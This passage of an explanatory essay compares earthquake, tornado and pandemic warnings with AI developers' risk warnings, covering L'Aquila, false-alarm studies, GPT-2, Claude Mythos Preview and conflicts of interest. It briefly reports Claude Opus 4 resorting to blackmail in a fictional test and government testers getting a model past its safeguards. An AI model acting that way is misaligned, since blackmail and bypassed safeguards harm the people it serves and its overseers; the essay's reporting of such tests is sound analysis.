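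More than 5,000 scientists signed a petition supporting the seven men, which stated that "to expect more of science at this time is unreasonable". They thought the court had in effect punished the men for failing to predict an earthquake. *The L'Aquila Seven* (Alemanno and Lauta, 2014) rejects this view. It argues that the men had to answer because they knew a small risk of a major earthquake remained but did not tell the public, and because they should have known the risk was larger than they judged. *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"* (Etienne and Palermo, 2012) also treats the case as one about public communication. It argues that Italian officials had sometimes played down dangers to calm people, and faced few consequences if they were wrong.

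The charge of false reassurance fits De Bernardinis well, because "no danger" was untrue when he said it, whether or not an earthquake followed. It fits the scientists less well, because a court that faults experts for rating a risk too low is punishing them for an estimate, and a single earthquake cannot show that an estimate of, say, 1 per cent was too low.

The appeal court cleared the six scientists on November 10, 2014. It used the formula that no crime had taken place, according to IAPG's *The L'Aquila earthquake case* (2014), a note by an association for ethics in the earth sciences. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence to two years. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, confirmed both decisions on November 20, 2015. The higher courts disagreed with Billi on three main points:

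- **Duty.** Billi held that the scientists shared the department's duty to protect and inform the public. The higher courts held that they owed the department scientific advice, and that only the department answered for what it told the public.
- **Quality of the advice.** Billi expected an assessment of the buildings and of the people in them. The higher courts found that no regulation prescribed one, that the participants already knew about the buildings, and that the scientists had used the best available knowledge about the swarm.
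- **Knowledge of the publicity.** Billi thought the scientists knew the meeting had a public purpose and should have corrected misleading statements. The appeal court found no proof that they knew a public statement would follow.

De Bernardinis remained guilty because he spoke for the department and should have considered how an official assurance would affect people's behaviour. Stati's closing remark casts some doubt on the finding about publicity because it mentioned the press conference, although the scientists had already finished giving their advice. Imperiale and Vanclay object more broadly that the courts treated risk as the chance of an earthquake and ignored how badly one would hurt the people of L'Aquila.

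A lawyer for the victims complained that the 2014 ruling had made De Bernardinis the only scapegoat, Blitz Quotidiano reported. According to AGI (2016), a judge in a separate trial acquitted Bertolaso in 2016, although he had inspired the meeting. Il Sussidiario's *SENTENZA CHOC TERREMOTO L'AQUILA* reports that in a later civil case, an appeal court cleared the prime minister's office of responsibility for the deaths of seven students and called the students' conduct that night "incautious".

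### A hundred times a very small number

The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting distinguishes a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen, from a forecast, which gives a probability. It measures the effect of new evidence by the probability gain:

gain = probability given the recent tremors / long-term probability

Suppose a damaging earthquake strikes an area on average once in 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The probability on an ordinary day is 0.001 per cent. If a swarm of small earthquakes multiplies that by 100, the daily probability rises to 0.1 per cent. Over a week at that level, the probability is about 0.7 per cent, so about 993 of every 1,000 such weeks will pass without the damaging earthquake. Officials could accurately describe it as either "a hundred times as likely as usual" or "very unlikely", but a listener who hears only one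 of these descriptions will be misled.

Seismologists later calculated real figures of this kind for L'Aquila. One model treats every earthquake as able to trigger others. For the day before the disaster, it gives a gain of 5 to 25 over an area of about 3,600 square kilometres, and of about 100 within the 100 square kilometres where the swarm was concentrated. Even there, the daily probability stayed far below 1 per cent. A second method, based on how often foreshocks have preceded large earthquakes, gives a probability of about 0.8 per cent over three days. The commission warns that such gains are highly uncertain and that reasonable models can differ tenfold.

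It is easy to confuse the share of strong earthquakes that follow a moderate tremor with the chance that a moderate tremor will lead to a strong earthquake. Of 26 strong Italian earthquakes in 60 years, 6 (23 per cent) followed a moderate foreshock nearby within three days. The chance that a moderate tremor will lead to a strong earthquake is lower, because earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so most moderate tremors are not followed by a strong one.

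California had a similar scare the same month. More than 50 small earthquakes occurred near Bombay Beach, at the southern end of the San Andreas fault, the largest a magnitude 4.8 on March 24, 2009. A state panel of experts conferred by telephone within three and a half hours. It estimated that the chance of a major earthquake over the next several days might have risen to between 1 and 5 per cent, about 100 to 500 times the usual level. No larger earthquake followed.

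The panel had a scale to work with. Since 1991 it had generally sorted the three-day probability of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more into four levels:

| Level | Probability over three days | Use in nearly 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | Over 25% | Never |
| B | 5–25% | Twice |
| C | 1–5% | About ten times |
| D | 0.1–1% | More common, but without formal alerts |

With a probability of 0.8 per cent, L'Aquila would have been at level D on the Californian scale, at which California issued no alert. The comparison is loose because that scale concerns larger earthquakes, but it suggests that a better alert threshold, without other changes, might have left the people of L'Aquila with no official information.

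### Publish the number every day

*Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), the first summary from the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, therefore recommended that Italy publish earthquake probabilities continuously, in quiet periods as well as during a crisis. People who have seen the figure move between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent for years can judge what 0.1 per cent means. Regular official figures also make the public less likely to turn to unofficial forecasters like Giuliani.

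It also wanted the authorities to decide in advance which probability would trigger which action, and to support those decisions with cost-benefit analysis where possible. Under the cost-loss rule, a probability of 0.1 per cent justifies only precautions that cost less than a thousandth of the loss they prevent. A probability that low doesn't justify evacuating a city, but it may well justify additional monitoring, putting emergency services on alert and telling residents that the danger has risen, so that they can take free precautions such as moving a heavy wardrobe away from a bed.

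The commission names some of the proposal's weaknesses. Nobody had systematically studied what precautions at such low probabilities achieve. Reporters and the public often misread probabilities, and a government can lose credibility if it seems to overreact. The commission also considered strict building codes far more effective than any short-term forecast. Its independence was open to question, because Bertolaso had appointed it and Dolce had helped to brief it. But its central recommendation would have shown that the department's assurance was false, so it hardly reads as a defence of the department.

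### Japan's two advisories

Japan has since put much the same idea into practice. Its government estimated in 2024 that the Nankai Trough, a plate boundary off the country's southern coast, had a 70 to 80 per cent chance of producing an earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9 within 30 years. That works out at roughly 0.1 per cent in an average week. A second scheme, introduced in 2022, covers the trenches off Hokkaido and the Sanriku coast, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake had preceded the Tohoku disaster by two days. Under both schemes, a large earthquake in the area can lead the Japan Meteorological Agency to issue an advisory for about a week. The agency has used each for the first time as follows:

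| | Nankai Trough, August 2024 | Off Hokkaido and Sanriku, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First earthquake | Magnitude 7.1, August 8 | Magnitude 7.5, December 8 |
| Stated chance of magnitude 8 or more within a week | About one in several hundred | About one in 100 |
| Requested actions | Carry on with daily life; check evacuation routes, supplies and furniture | Carry on with daily life; be ready to leave at once, even at night |
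| What followed | No such earthquake | No such earthquake |

The Nankai figure comes from a count of past earthquakes. Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide, six (0.4 per cent) were followed within seven days by one of about magnitude 8 or more in the same area. The risk described in the advisory was therefore several times the usual level, but the chance that no such earthquake would follow was still more than 99 per cent.

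The requested actions cost very little, but in August 2024 many people and organisations went further. The prime minister cancelled a trip to Central Asia, a railway company slowed its bullet trains on part of the line, and some resorts closed their beaches at the height of the summer holidays. Shoppers emptied shelves of water and rice. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at the Nomura Research Institute, estimated the loss in travel spending at nearly 200 billion yen. Most of that loss came from precautions the government had not requested. Stating a probability and listing a few actions did not prevent this, perhaps because few people had seen the advisory before.

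In December 2025 the agency issued its advisory in the middle of the night, less than three hours after an earthquake that had already caused a tsunami. The advisory covered 182 municipalities from Hokkaido to Chiba. The stated probability was higher than in 2024, and officials again asked people to keep working and travelling. No cost estimate comparable to Kiuchi's is available, so we cannot tell whether the public had learned to respond more moderately.

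Both advisories gave readers information that residents of L'Aquila lacked: the probability of an earthquake, the period that probability covered, a list of actions to take and a plain statement that the earthquake would probably not happen.

### What can a reader do with "cannot rule out"?

AI developers often take precautions because they cannot show that a model is safe. At L'Aquila, by contrast, a spokesman reassured the public when the committee had only been unable to say that a disaster was coming.

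In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. They included filters that look for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and tighter protection of the model's weights. Anthropic designed the filters to block a narrow range of requests, so most users would notice little. OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the system High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, also as a precaution, OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

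This trigger is workable for the developer because the company applies a set of safeguards whenever it cannot show that the model is below the threshold, and it can do so without knowing the probability. The classification also places little burden on outsiders if it proves unnecessary.

Outsiders learn much less from it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. A hospital's head of computer security had 25 days' notice, enough to install overdue updates and test backups. But "cannot rule out" is true whether the probability is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. Nobody could have ruled out an earthquake at L'Aquila on any day of the previous century. No later event can prove such a statement wrong, which also protects whoever makes it.

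A statement modelled on the Japanese advisories would have been more useful. With invented figures, it might read: "We think there is a 30 to 60 per cent chance that further tests will place this model at Critical. We expect the results by September 1. Until then, operators of essential services should install outstanding security updates and check that they can restore their systems."

An AI developer would have less evidence for a probability than Japan's forecasters, who could count 1,437 earlier earthquakes. It has only a handful of models, each unlike the last, so its staff would have to rely on judgement and might be able to defend only a wide range. Even a wide range would distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 50 per cent chance. And because the model already exists, further testing can show what it can do, whereas no test in March 2009 could have settled whether an earthquake would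 come in April. A developer can therefore say when it expects to know more.

### From "very low" to "low"

Verbal ratings pose a similar difficulty. Anthropic publishes system cards describing the abilities and risks of its models. In these cards, it rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September.

A change from "very low" to "low" shows the direction of the change but not its size. It could describe a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a hundredfold increase like the one at L'Aquila, or a rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent, which is proportionally small but at a much higher level of danger. A new rating may also reflect better evidence about an unchanged danger, just as a new seismometer can reveal tremors that were always there.

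Other fields attach numbers to such words. The UN's climate panel, for example, uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1 per cent. A developer could similarly define its ratings for a named kind of harm over a stated period, and say what its customers should do at each rating. At "low", a company that lets a model work unattended on its systems might require a person to approve any irreversible step. That would take a few minutes a day, and it would make sense even if the harm remained very improbable.

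## Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Officials who warn while a disaster is still improbable will raise many false alarms. Under the cost-loss rule, these are acceptable if acting is cheap enough, but the rule assumes that people respond to the tenth alarm as readily as to the first. Many forecasters doubt this and fear a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a real warning because earlier ones were false. American tornado warnings provide much of the evidence, because about three in four are false alarms and the share varies from place to place.

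### Deaths and injuries

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter analysed deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. For each area they calculated the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. They compared casualties between areas, allowing for differences such as tornado strength and the length of the advance warning.

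Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. When that share was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. The effect was about as large as that of lead time, the time between a warning and the tornado. Simmons and Sutter infer that the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, could not save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms.

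The study used death counts, so it didn't rely on people's memories or stated intentions. But it did not observe whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis did not account for.

### What people did and what they believed

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned households within about a month of 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked people what they had done. They completed 804 interviews. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have acted. Each extra percentage point in that ratio lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 2 per cent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by nearly 5 per cent.

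Yet the people interviewed had little idea how often warnings in their area were false. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65 per cent answered 1 or 2, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings were false. Their ratings did not predict whether they had acted. False alarms therefore seem to have changed people's behaviour without changing how common they thought false alarms were, even though that belief is supposed to explain the effect.

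People may learn from experience without being able to put a number on it. The counties may also have differed in some other way. Because the ratio varied only between the 17 counties, the 804 interviews are weaker evidence about its effect than their number suggests. Only 11 per cent of the households sampled took part, and 31 per cent of those interviewed were over 65, compared with about 13 per cent of the counties' residents.

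*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) matched a large regional survey with the weather service's records. It found that an area's record of false alarms and missed tornadoes partly explains how accurate people there think the warnings are. People who think the warnings are inaccurate trust the service less, and people who trust it less are less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. Because missed tornadoes also reduced trust, an agency that warns less often to protect its credibility may still lose credibility by missing more of them.

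### A result that points the other way

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, people estimated that 39 per cent of warnings were false alarms, but the true figure for their counties was about 87 per cent. The true figure did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who gave higher estimates were slightly more likely to report acting, with odds about 8 per cent higher for every ten percentage points in their estimate.

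After a false alarm, 58 per cent of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess it. They reported relief and gratitude, and hardly any more anger than during the warning. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a tornado warning when they are unsure whether to do so.

Taking shelter could lead people to expect false alarms, rather than the other way round. People who shelter at every warning will notice each time no tornado comes, while those who ignore a warning may soon forget it. People who say in a survey that they will respond to the next warning may also not do so. In the same surveys, 55 per cent said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, which takes time when a tornado may be minutes away.

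### Why do the studies disagree?

The null result for the true ratio is harder to dismiss, because the online surveys were large enough to detect an effect of the size that Trainor and colleagues found. Their telephone interviews imply that if the ratio rises by 20 percentage points, the odds of taking any action fall by about 33 per cent. The published coefficients and standard errors from the online surveys give 95 per cent confidence intervals that exclude a fall that large. For the same rise in the ratio, the interval runs from a 6 per cent fall to a 33 per cent rise in the odds for one pair of surveys, and from a 12 per cent fall to a 28 per cent rise for the other.

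Differences in method may explain some of the gap. Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific recent event, while the online surveys relied on older memories. The southeastern counties also already had very high false-alarm ratios, and for nearly a third of respondents, every recent warning in their county had been false. A rise from 40 to 60 per cent may make people less likely to heed warnings than a rise from 80 to 100 would.

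The kind of false alarm matters too. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35 per cent described one that should not have been issued. Others thought of siren tests or broken equipment. The weather service didn't tell the public afterwards that a warning had been a false alarm, or why, so people had to work out for themselves which kind they had heard.

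Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London, concludes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as readily to the next warning, but that repeated false alarms can weaken the response over time. Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington state, has had several false alarms from its sirens. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove up to the evacuation site each time and waited for residents who never came. One woman said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew this was probably the wrong decision.

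The Carnation evidence comes from one town, and a siren that goes off by mistake gives people a better reason for distrust than a storm that changes course. The tornado studies can't separate these two kinds of false alarm because they count all false alarms the same way.

False alarms explain only a small part of why people ignore warnings. In the online surveys, false-alarm ratios, perceived accuracy and personal characteristics together accounted for less than 20 per cent of the variation in whether people acted.

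### Sixty nights of road salt

An experimenter can change the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 388 students play the manager of a road maintenance company, and analyzed the results from 354 of them. On each of 60 nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer advised most of the students when to salt.

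By the cost-loss rule, it pays to salt when the probability of frost is above 1,000 / 5,000, or 20 per cent. Some groups had an adviser set at that level, and others had one that was more or less cautious:

| Advises salting at a frost probability of | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
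| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

Students with the most cautious adviser trusted and followed it less, and made worse decisions, than those with the 20 per cent adviser. The effect was moderate. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as saying these results were the first evidence they knew of from a controlled experiment for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions.

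Reducing false alarms from 64 to 60 per cent made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice or how well they decided. Reducing them to 53 per cent made their decisions worse, because the adviser now missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. If an agency can cut false alarms only by raising its warning threshold, it will miss many real events for each small reduction.

Showing students the probability of frost alongside the advice improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. After a mild night, "30 per cent chance of frost" doesn't look like a mistake the way "salt the roads" does. In related experiments with the same task, the probability helped but an explanation of the arithmetic behind the advice didn't. However, students who saw a probability without advice tended to risk not salting when the chance of frost was only just high enough to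 justify it. The combination worked best, which supports the Japanese practice of publishing both a probability and a list of actions.

In another version, students who began with a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. The participants were all undergraduates playing for a few dollars, and they played through sixty nights in one sitting, so alarms came much closer together than they do in any town.

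### Where should the threshold go if people tire of alarms?

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) extends the cost-loss rule to cases where the public's response depends on the false-alarm rate. If people respond less as false alarms become more common, the best threshold for warning is higher than under the simple rule. The agency then misses some events it could have warned of, but more people act on the warnings it gives.

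The invented observatory with its two triggers shows how this works. With a cost of 1 unit and a preventable loss of 50, as before, the triggers save the following if everybody responds:

200 earthquakes a day: 6 hits × 50 − 15 alarms × 1 = 285 units

50 earthquakes a day: 9 hits × 50 − 45 alarms × 1 = 405 units

If only some people respond, both the savings and the costs shrink in proportion. The lower trigger is therefore still better as long as the response to its alarms is at least 285 / 405, or 70 per cent, of the response to the higher trigger's alarms.

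The lower trigger raises the false-alarm ratio from 60 to 80 per cent. Suppose half the residents respond when the ratio is 60 per cent. If their response falls as fast as Trainor and colleagues found for any protective action, 40 per cent still respond at the higher ratio, and the lower trigger is better, by 162 units to about 143. If it falls as fast as they found for sheltering, only 27 per cent respond, and the higher trigger is better, by about 143 units to 111. If the ratio makes no difference, as the online surveys suggest, the lower trigger is much better. Tornado figures may not apply to volcanoes, but the example shows that the choice of trigger can depend on an effect whose size researchers have not yet established.

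The effect may also depend on how common the hazard is. In 2022 Yohei Sawada and colleagues published a computer model of a town whose trust in flood warnings rises and falls with their accuracy. Trust mattered more in a town where floods were rare, as they are behind high levees, than in one that flooded often, because people who have never seen a flood can't remember what to do and must rely on the warning. Trust also mattered more to the value of the warning system as its forecasts improved. These results follow from the model's assumptions about how people gain and lose trust, so they are better treated as a hypothesis than as evidence about real towns. If the hypothesis is right, trust should matter a good deal for AI warnings, since nobody has lived through the disasters that developers warn about.

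### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, but published only a small version. OpenAI said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

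Many people have since cited GPT-2 as an example of needless alarm. OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, and it presented the gradual release as an experiment in how to publish such models. The delay also did little harm, mainly making outside researchers wait nine months for the full version.

But the warning about GPT-2 is easier to judge than most, because OpenAI later released the full model. Anyone could download it after November 2019, and the feared flood of fake news from it did not follow. A few years later, much stronger models did make machine-written spam common. So OpenAI was probably wrong about how dangerous GPT-2 was, but closer to right about where the technology was heading. The public remembers the apparent mistake more easily because the warning was about GPT-2 and the spam came from other models.

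### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a group of partner organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. The company said that AI models could now find and exploit such flaws better than nearly all human experts. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

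The computer scientist Cal Newport put the sceptics' case about a week later. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, makes three main points:

- **The ability was not new.** In 2024 researchers had reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of the known flaws they gave it. Anthropic had said that its earlier model Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown ones.
- **The measured gain was modest.** Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6.
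- **Cheaper models could do some of the same work.** The security researcher Stanislav Fort gave eight existing models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had publicised, and all eight found it. Another researcher noted that the model's attack on the Firefox browser worked only with common protections switched off.

Newport concludes that readers should almost entirely discount what AI companies claim until outsiders have checked it.

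The first point is fair, and newspapers that treated the ability as a sudden surprise were wrong. The second depends on how one reads the scores, since a rise from 66.6 to 83.1 per cent also means the model failed about half as often. The third is weaker than it looks, because a model that searches a whole operating system has to find the right few lines among millions. A reader replied under the article that Fort's company had given the small models the faulty code, often with a hint about what to look for. The company itself says its results are an upper limit on what those models would manage alone.

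The UK's AI Security Institute ran the kind of outside checks Newport asks for. Mythos Preview's success in the institute's longest cyber tasks and in the 32-step network attack described earlier supports Anthropic's claim about the model's ability. The tests do not show how far the model was ahead of Opus 4.6, which was only two months older, or what criminals would have done with it if Anthropic had released it publicly.

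### When a successful warning looks false

That last question may never have a clear answer. If the partners repair the flaws and no wave of attacks follows, the public will see the same thing as after a false alarm.

The usual example is the year 2000 problem. Older programs stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers spent years correcting them, governments spent billions, and the United Nations set up a centre to coordinate the work. When January 1 passed quietly, many people decided the danger had been imaginary.

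The lack of serious Y2K failures could mean either that the repairs worked or that they weren't needed, so better evidence comes from places where repairs were missing or late. A hospital computer in Sheffield that still had the fault miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, which shows that the fault was real and could hurt people. But some countries spent far less than the United States and Britain and also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. That comparison is imperfect because those countries used software that American companies had already corrected.

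The same approach would work for Mythos Preview. Software makers can confirm how many of the reported flaws were real, and testers can attack an unrepaired copy of the software in a laboratory. The most useful evidence would come from computers whose owners did not install the repairs. Suppose attackers break into 5 per cent of 2,000 unrepaired servers and 0.1 per cent of 10,000 repaired ones. If the repair explains the whole difference, it prevented about 490 break-ins, and the warning was right even though most owners saw nothing happen. If the rates are equally low in both groups, the danger was probably smaller than the warning implied. Owners who skip repairs may be careless in other ways, so an investigator would need to compare similar organisations.

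Investigators should choose these comparisons when the warning goes out. Otherwise, the company can credit its precautions for any month without an incident, and critics can cite the same month as proof that the warning was hype.

### How many false alarms is one disaster worth?

The AI researcher Katja Grace argues that people are too afraid of seeming to cry wolf. She points out that the boy in the fable lied, whereas people now use the phrase for anyone who raises an honest alarm about something that turns out well. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as answering a false alarm, it is worth answering up to 99 false alarms to save the flock once. She would rather people record and score predictions than ridicule every warning that isn't followed by a disaster.

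A commenter replied that the boy and the neighbours have different stakes. A false alarm may be a hundredth as bad as a wolf for the boy, but a tenth as bad for the neighbours, who own fewer of the sheep. The neighbours therefore have good reason to ignore his alarms long before he has good reason to stop raising them, and then nobody comes when there is a wolf.

Even when everybody has the same stakes, fewer false alarms are worth accepting if they make people stop listening. Suppose each false alarm makes 2 per cent of the remaining listeners give up for good. After 99 false alarms, only about 14 per cent would be left to respond to the real one. If we count both the cost of responding and the shrinking benefit, the number of false alarms worth accepting falls from 99 to 54. That is still a large number, so the objection weakens Grace's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. The 2 per cent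 figure is invented, and the tornado studies disagree about whether the true figure is above zero.

There is even less evidence about AI warnings. The journalist Kevin Roose has said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem", because new systems keep appearing and no catastrophe has followed. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false triggers erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with measurements of how people respond to AI warnings. Surveys often measure trust in AI or the companies that make it, but none appears to have tested whether people pay less attention to an AI warning after an earlier one came to nothing.

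Developers could collect some of this evidence themselves. A company that sends security warnings to its customers could record how many install the recommended update within a week, then compare the figures for warnings that follow a false alarm with those that follow a justified warning. It could also explain some false alarms to randomly chosen customers and see whether they respond faster than the others to the next warning.

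## Who should issue the warning?

People judge a warning partly by who issues it and what the issuer stands to gain. In 2009, WHO took advice on the influenza pandemic from a committee whose members it would not name, when its decisions could trigger large vaccine contracts. The arrangement for AI is even more awkward, because the company that builds a model usually also tests it, sets the threshold and announces the result.

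### WHO's unnamed advisers

The International Health Regulations require WHO to take expert advice before it declares or ends an international health emergency. The 2009 emergency committee first met on April 25, and WHO kept its members' names confidential to protect them from outside pressure. WHO normally named the members of an expert committee only after a consultation had finished. Many consultations took a single day, but the 2009 committee served for more than 15 months.

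In June 2010 the BMJ, a British medical journal, reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had also done paid work for drug companies that stood to profit from it. WHO had not disclosed this work. Within days, the Council of Europe published its own report, in which it disputed the definition of a pandemic, objected to the secrecy about the committee, and raised the possibility that the industry had influenced WHO's decisions. As an example of close ties to the industry, Doshi notes that government officials and academic influenza scientists belonged to the same research network, funded by GlaxoSmithKline and Roche, both makers of influenza drugs.

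WHO published the names and declared interests on August 10, 2010, the day it declared the pandemic over. Five members and one adviser had reported potential conflicts, and WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone.

The outside reviewers commissioned by WHO interviewed the BMJ's editor, a parliamentarian from the Council of Europe and executives of vaccine companies, and could read WHO's internal documents. They found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO or tried to, and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence either. They thought WHO's decisions reflected public health officials' habit of erring on the side of safety. But they criticised the secrecy, which "fed suspicions that the Organization had something to hide". They also faulted WHO for managing the declared interests too slowly, and for consulting only part of the committee before raising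 the alert from phase 4 to phase 5.

This finding doesn't rule out subtler influence. Experts who share funders and assumptions may agree without being pressed to, and such agreement leaves no incriminating document. Doshi quotes a warning about this from a study of the 1976 swine flu programme co-written by Harvey Fineberg, who later chaired the 2011 review. Fineberg and his co-author thought that expert panels tend towards "group think", and wanted competent scientists from outside the group to check their reasoning. The 2011 review asked for less. It recommended a wider range of specialists, including risk communicators, but didn't call for health economists, who might have questioned how much a government should spend on influenza.

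Its main remedy was to publish who the advisers are but keep their discussions private, so they could still speak frankly. WHO would disclose each member's name, background and relevant relationships when it proposed to appoint them, and would invite public comment during a trial period. WHO has since moved in this direction. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it named the members of its emergency committee while they were still advising it, and reported on conflicts of interest in its statements after meetings. Under the amended regulations, the director-general must also tell countries who is on the committee.

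### Scientists state the hazard, officials order the evacuation

In most countries with active volcanoes, the observatory describes the hazard, including which valleys a flow could reach, and a public official decides whether people must leave.

This division is meant to keep the probability estimate independent of the losses an evacuation would cause. An official who orders an evacuation has to answer for closed shops and abandoned livestock. If a volcanologist had to answer for them too, she would have a reason to understate the probability of an eruption, and nobody else would be able to tell.

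The case against having scientists assess the hazard and officials issue the warning is that officials may delay the warning or change it. By October 1985, Colombian scientists had drawn a map showing the town of Armero in the path of mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz, but officials hesitated over the cost and disruption of an evacuation. When the volcano erupted on the evening of November 13, the mudflow took about two and a half hours to reach the town, long enough for people to walk to higher ground. Nobody had ordered them to leave, and more than 20,000 died. At L'Aquila, a spokesman's reassurance replaced what the scientists had said.

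The objection is stronger when there is less time, which is why Japan lets its meteorological agency send tsunami warnings straight to the public.

### When the company that builds the hazard gives the warning

Neither an observatory nor a prefect earns money from the volcano. An AI developer both estimates how dangerous its model is and pays for the precautions, two roles that the volcanic alert system is meant to keep separate.

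Before a release, the company has reasons to play the danger down, because a higher rating may mean a delay, more expensive safeguards or fewer customers. It can also change the rules it uses to judge itself. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its next safety level, ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, before it reached ASL-3. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having published those tests. It replied that a revision of October 2024 had replaced the promise, and that its policy described the abilities that would call for ASL-4. The episode shows that a developer can loosen a commitment shortly before it would bind. It is poor evidence that Anthropic misjudged the model, since the company had just chosen the stricter rating as a precaution.

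A company may also reassure the public on weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

Candour can also bring a company bad publicity. Anthropic drew alarmed headlines and a good deal of abuse when it reported that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario. Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* suggested that other companies might respond by disclosing less. OpenAI had already released one model that spring without a system card, and Google had published a system card weeks late.

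Companies may also be tempted to play the danger up. A frightening model also seems impressive, as critics of the Mythos Preview announcement pointed out, and a company that helps define the danger may get to help write the rules. In 2024 OpenAI offered the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model and endorsed a bill to strengthen the institute. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* found it equally plausible that the company wanted safer models or influence over regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, The Decoder reported. A sceptic could reply that large companies can afford such tests more easily than small rivals, but the proposal also carries a risk for Anthropic because the agency could block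 its models.

In a single announcement, a developer may exaggerate both what its model can do and how well its safeguards work. Outsiders therefore can't correct for the bias by discounting all the developer's claims equally.

The best argument for having developers issue the warning is that they see the evidence first. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most research happens inside the leading companies, so outsiders struggle to tell how fast it is moving. METR's November report supports him. An earlier system card had put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR reached 1.9 because it could include unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

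Excluding developers from the warning chain would therefore waste lead time. It is more promising to have them report their findings and let others publish a different interpretation.

### Which outsiders can publish without consent?

Government institutes publish some of their test results. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the institutes got the model to give answers its safeguards should have blocked, a result few companies would choose to publicize. Britain's institute, AISI, also published the Zero Energy results and can write directly to ministers, as it did in November 2026.

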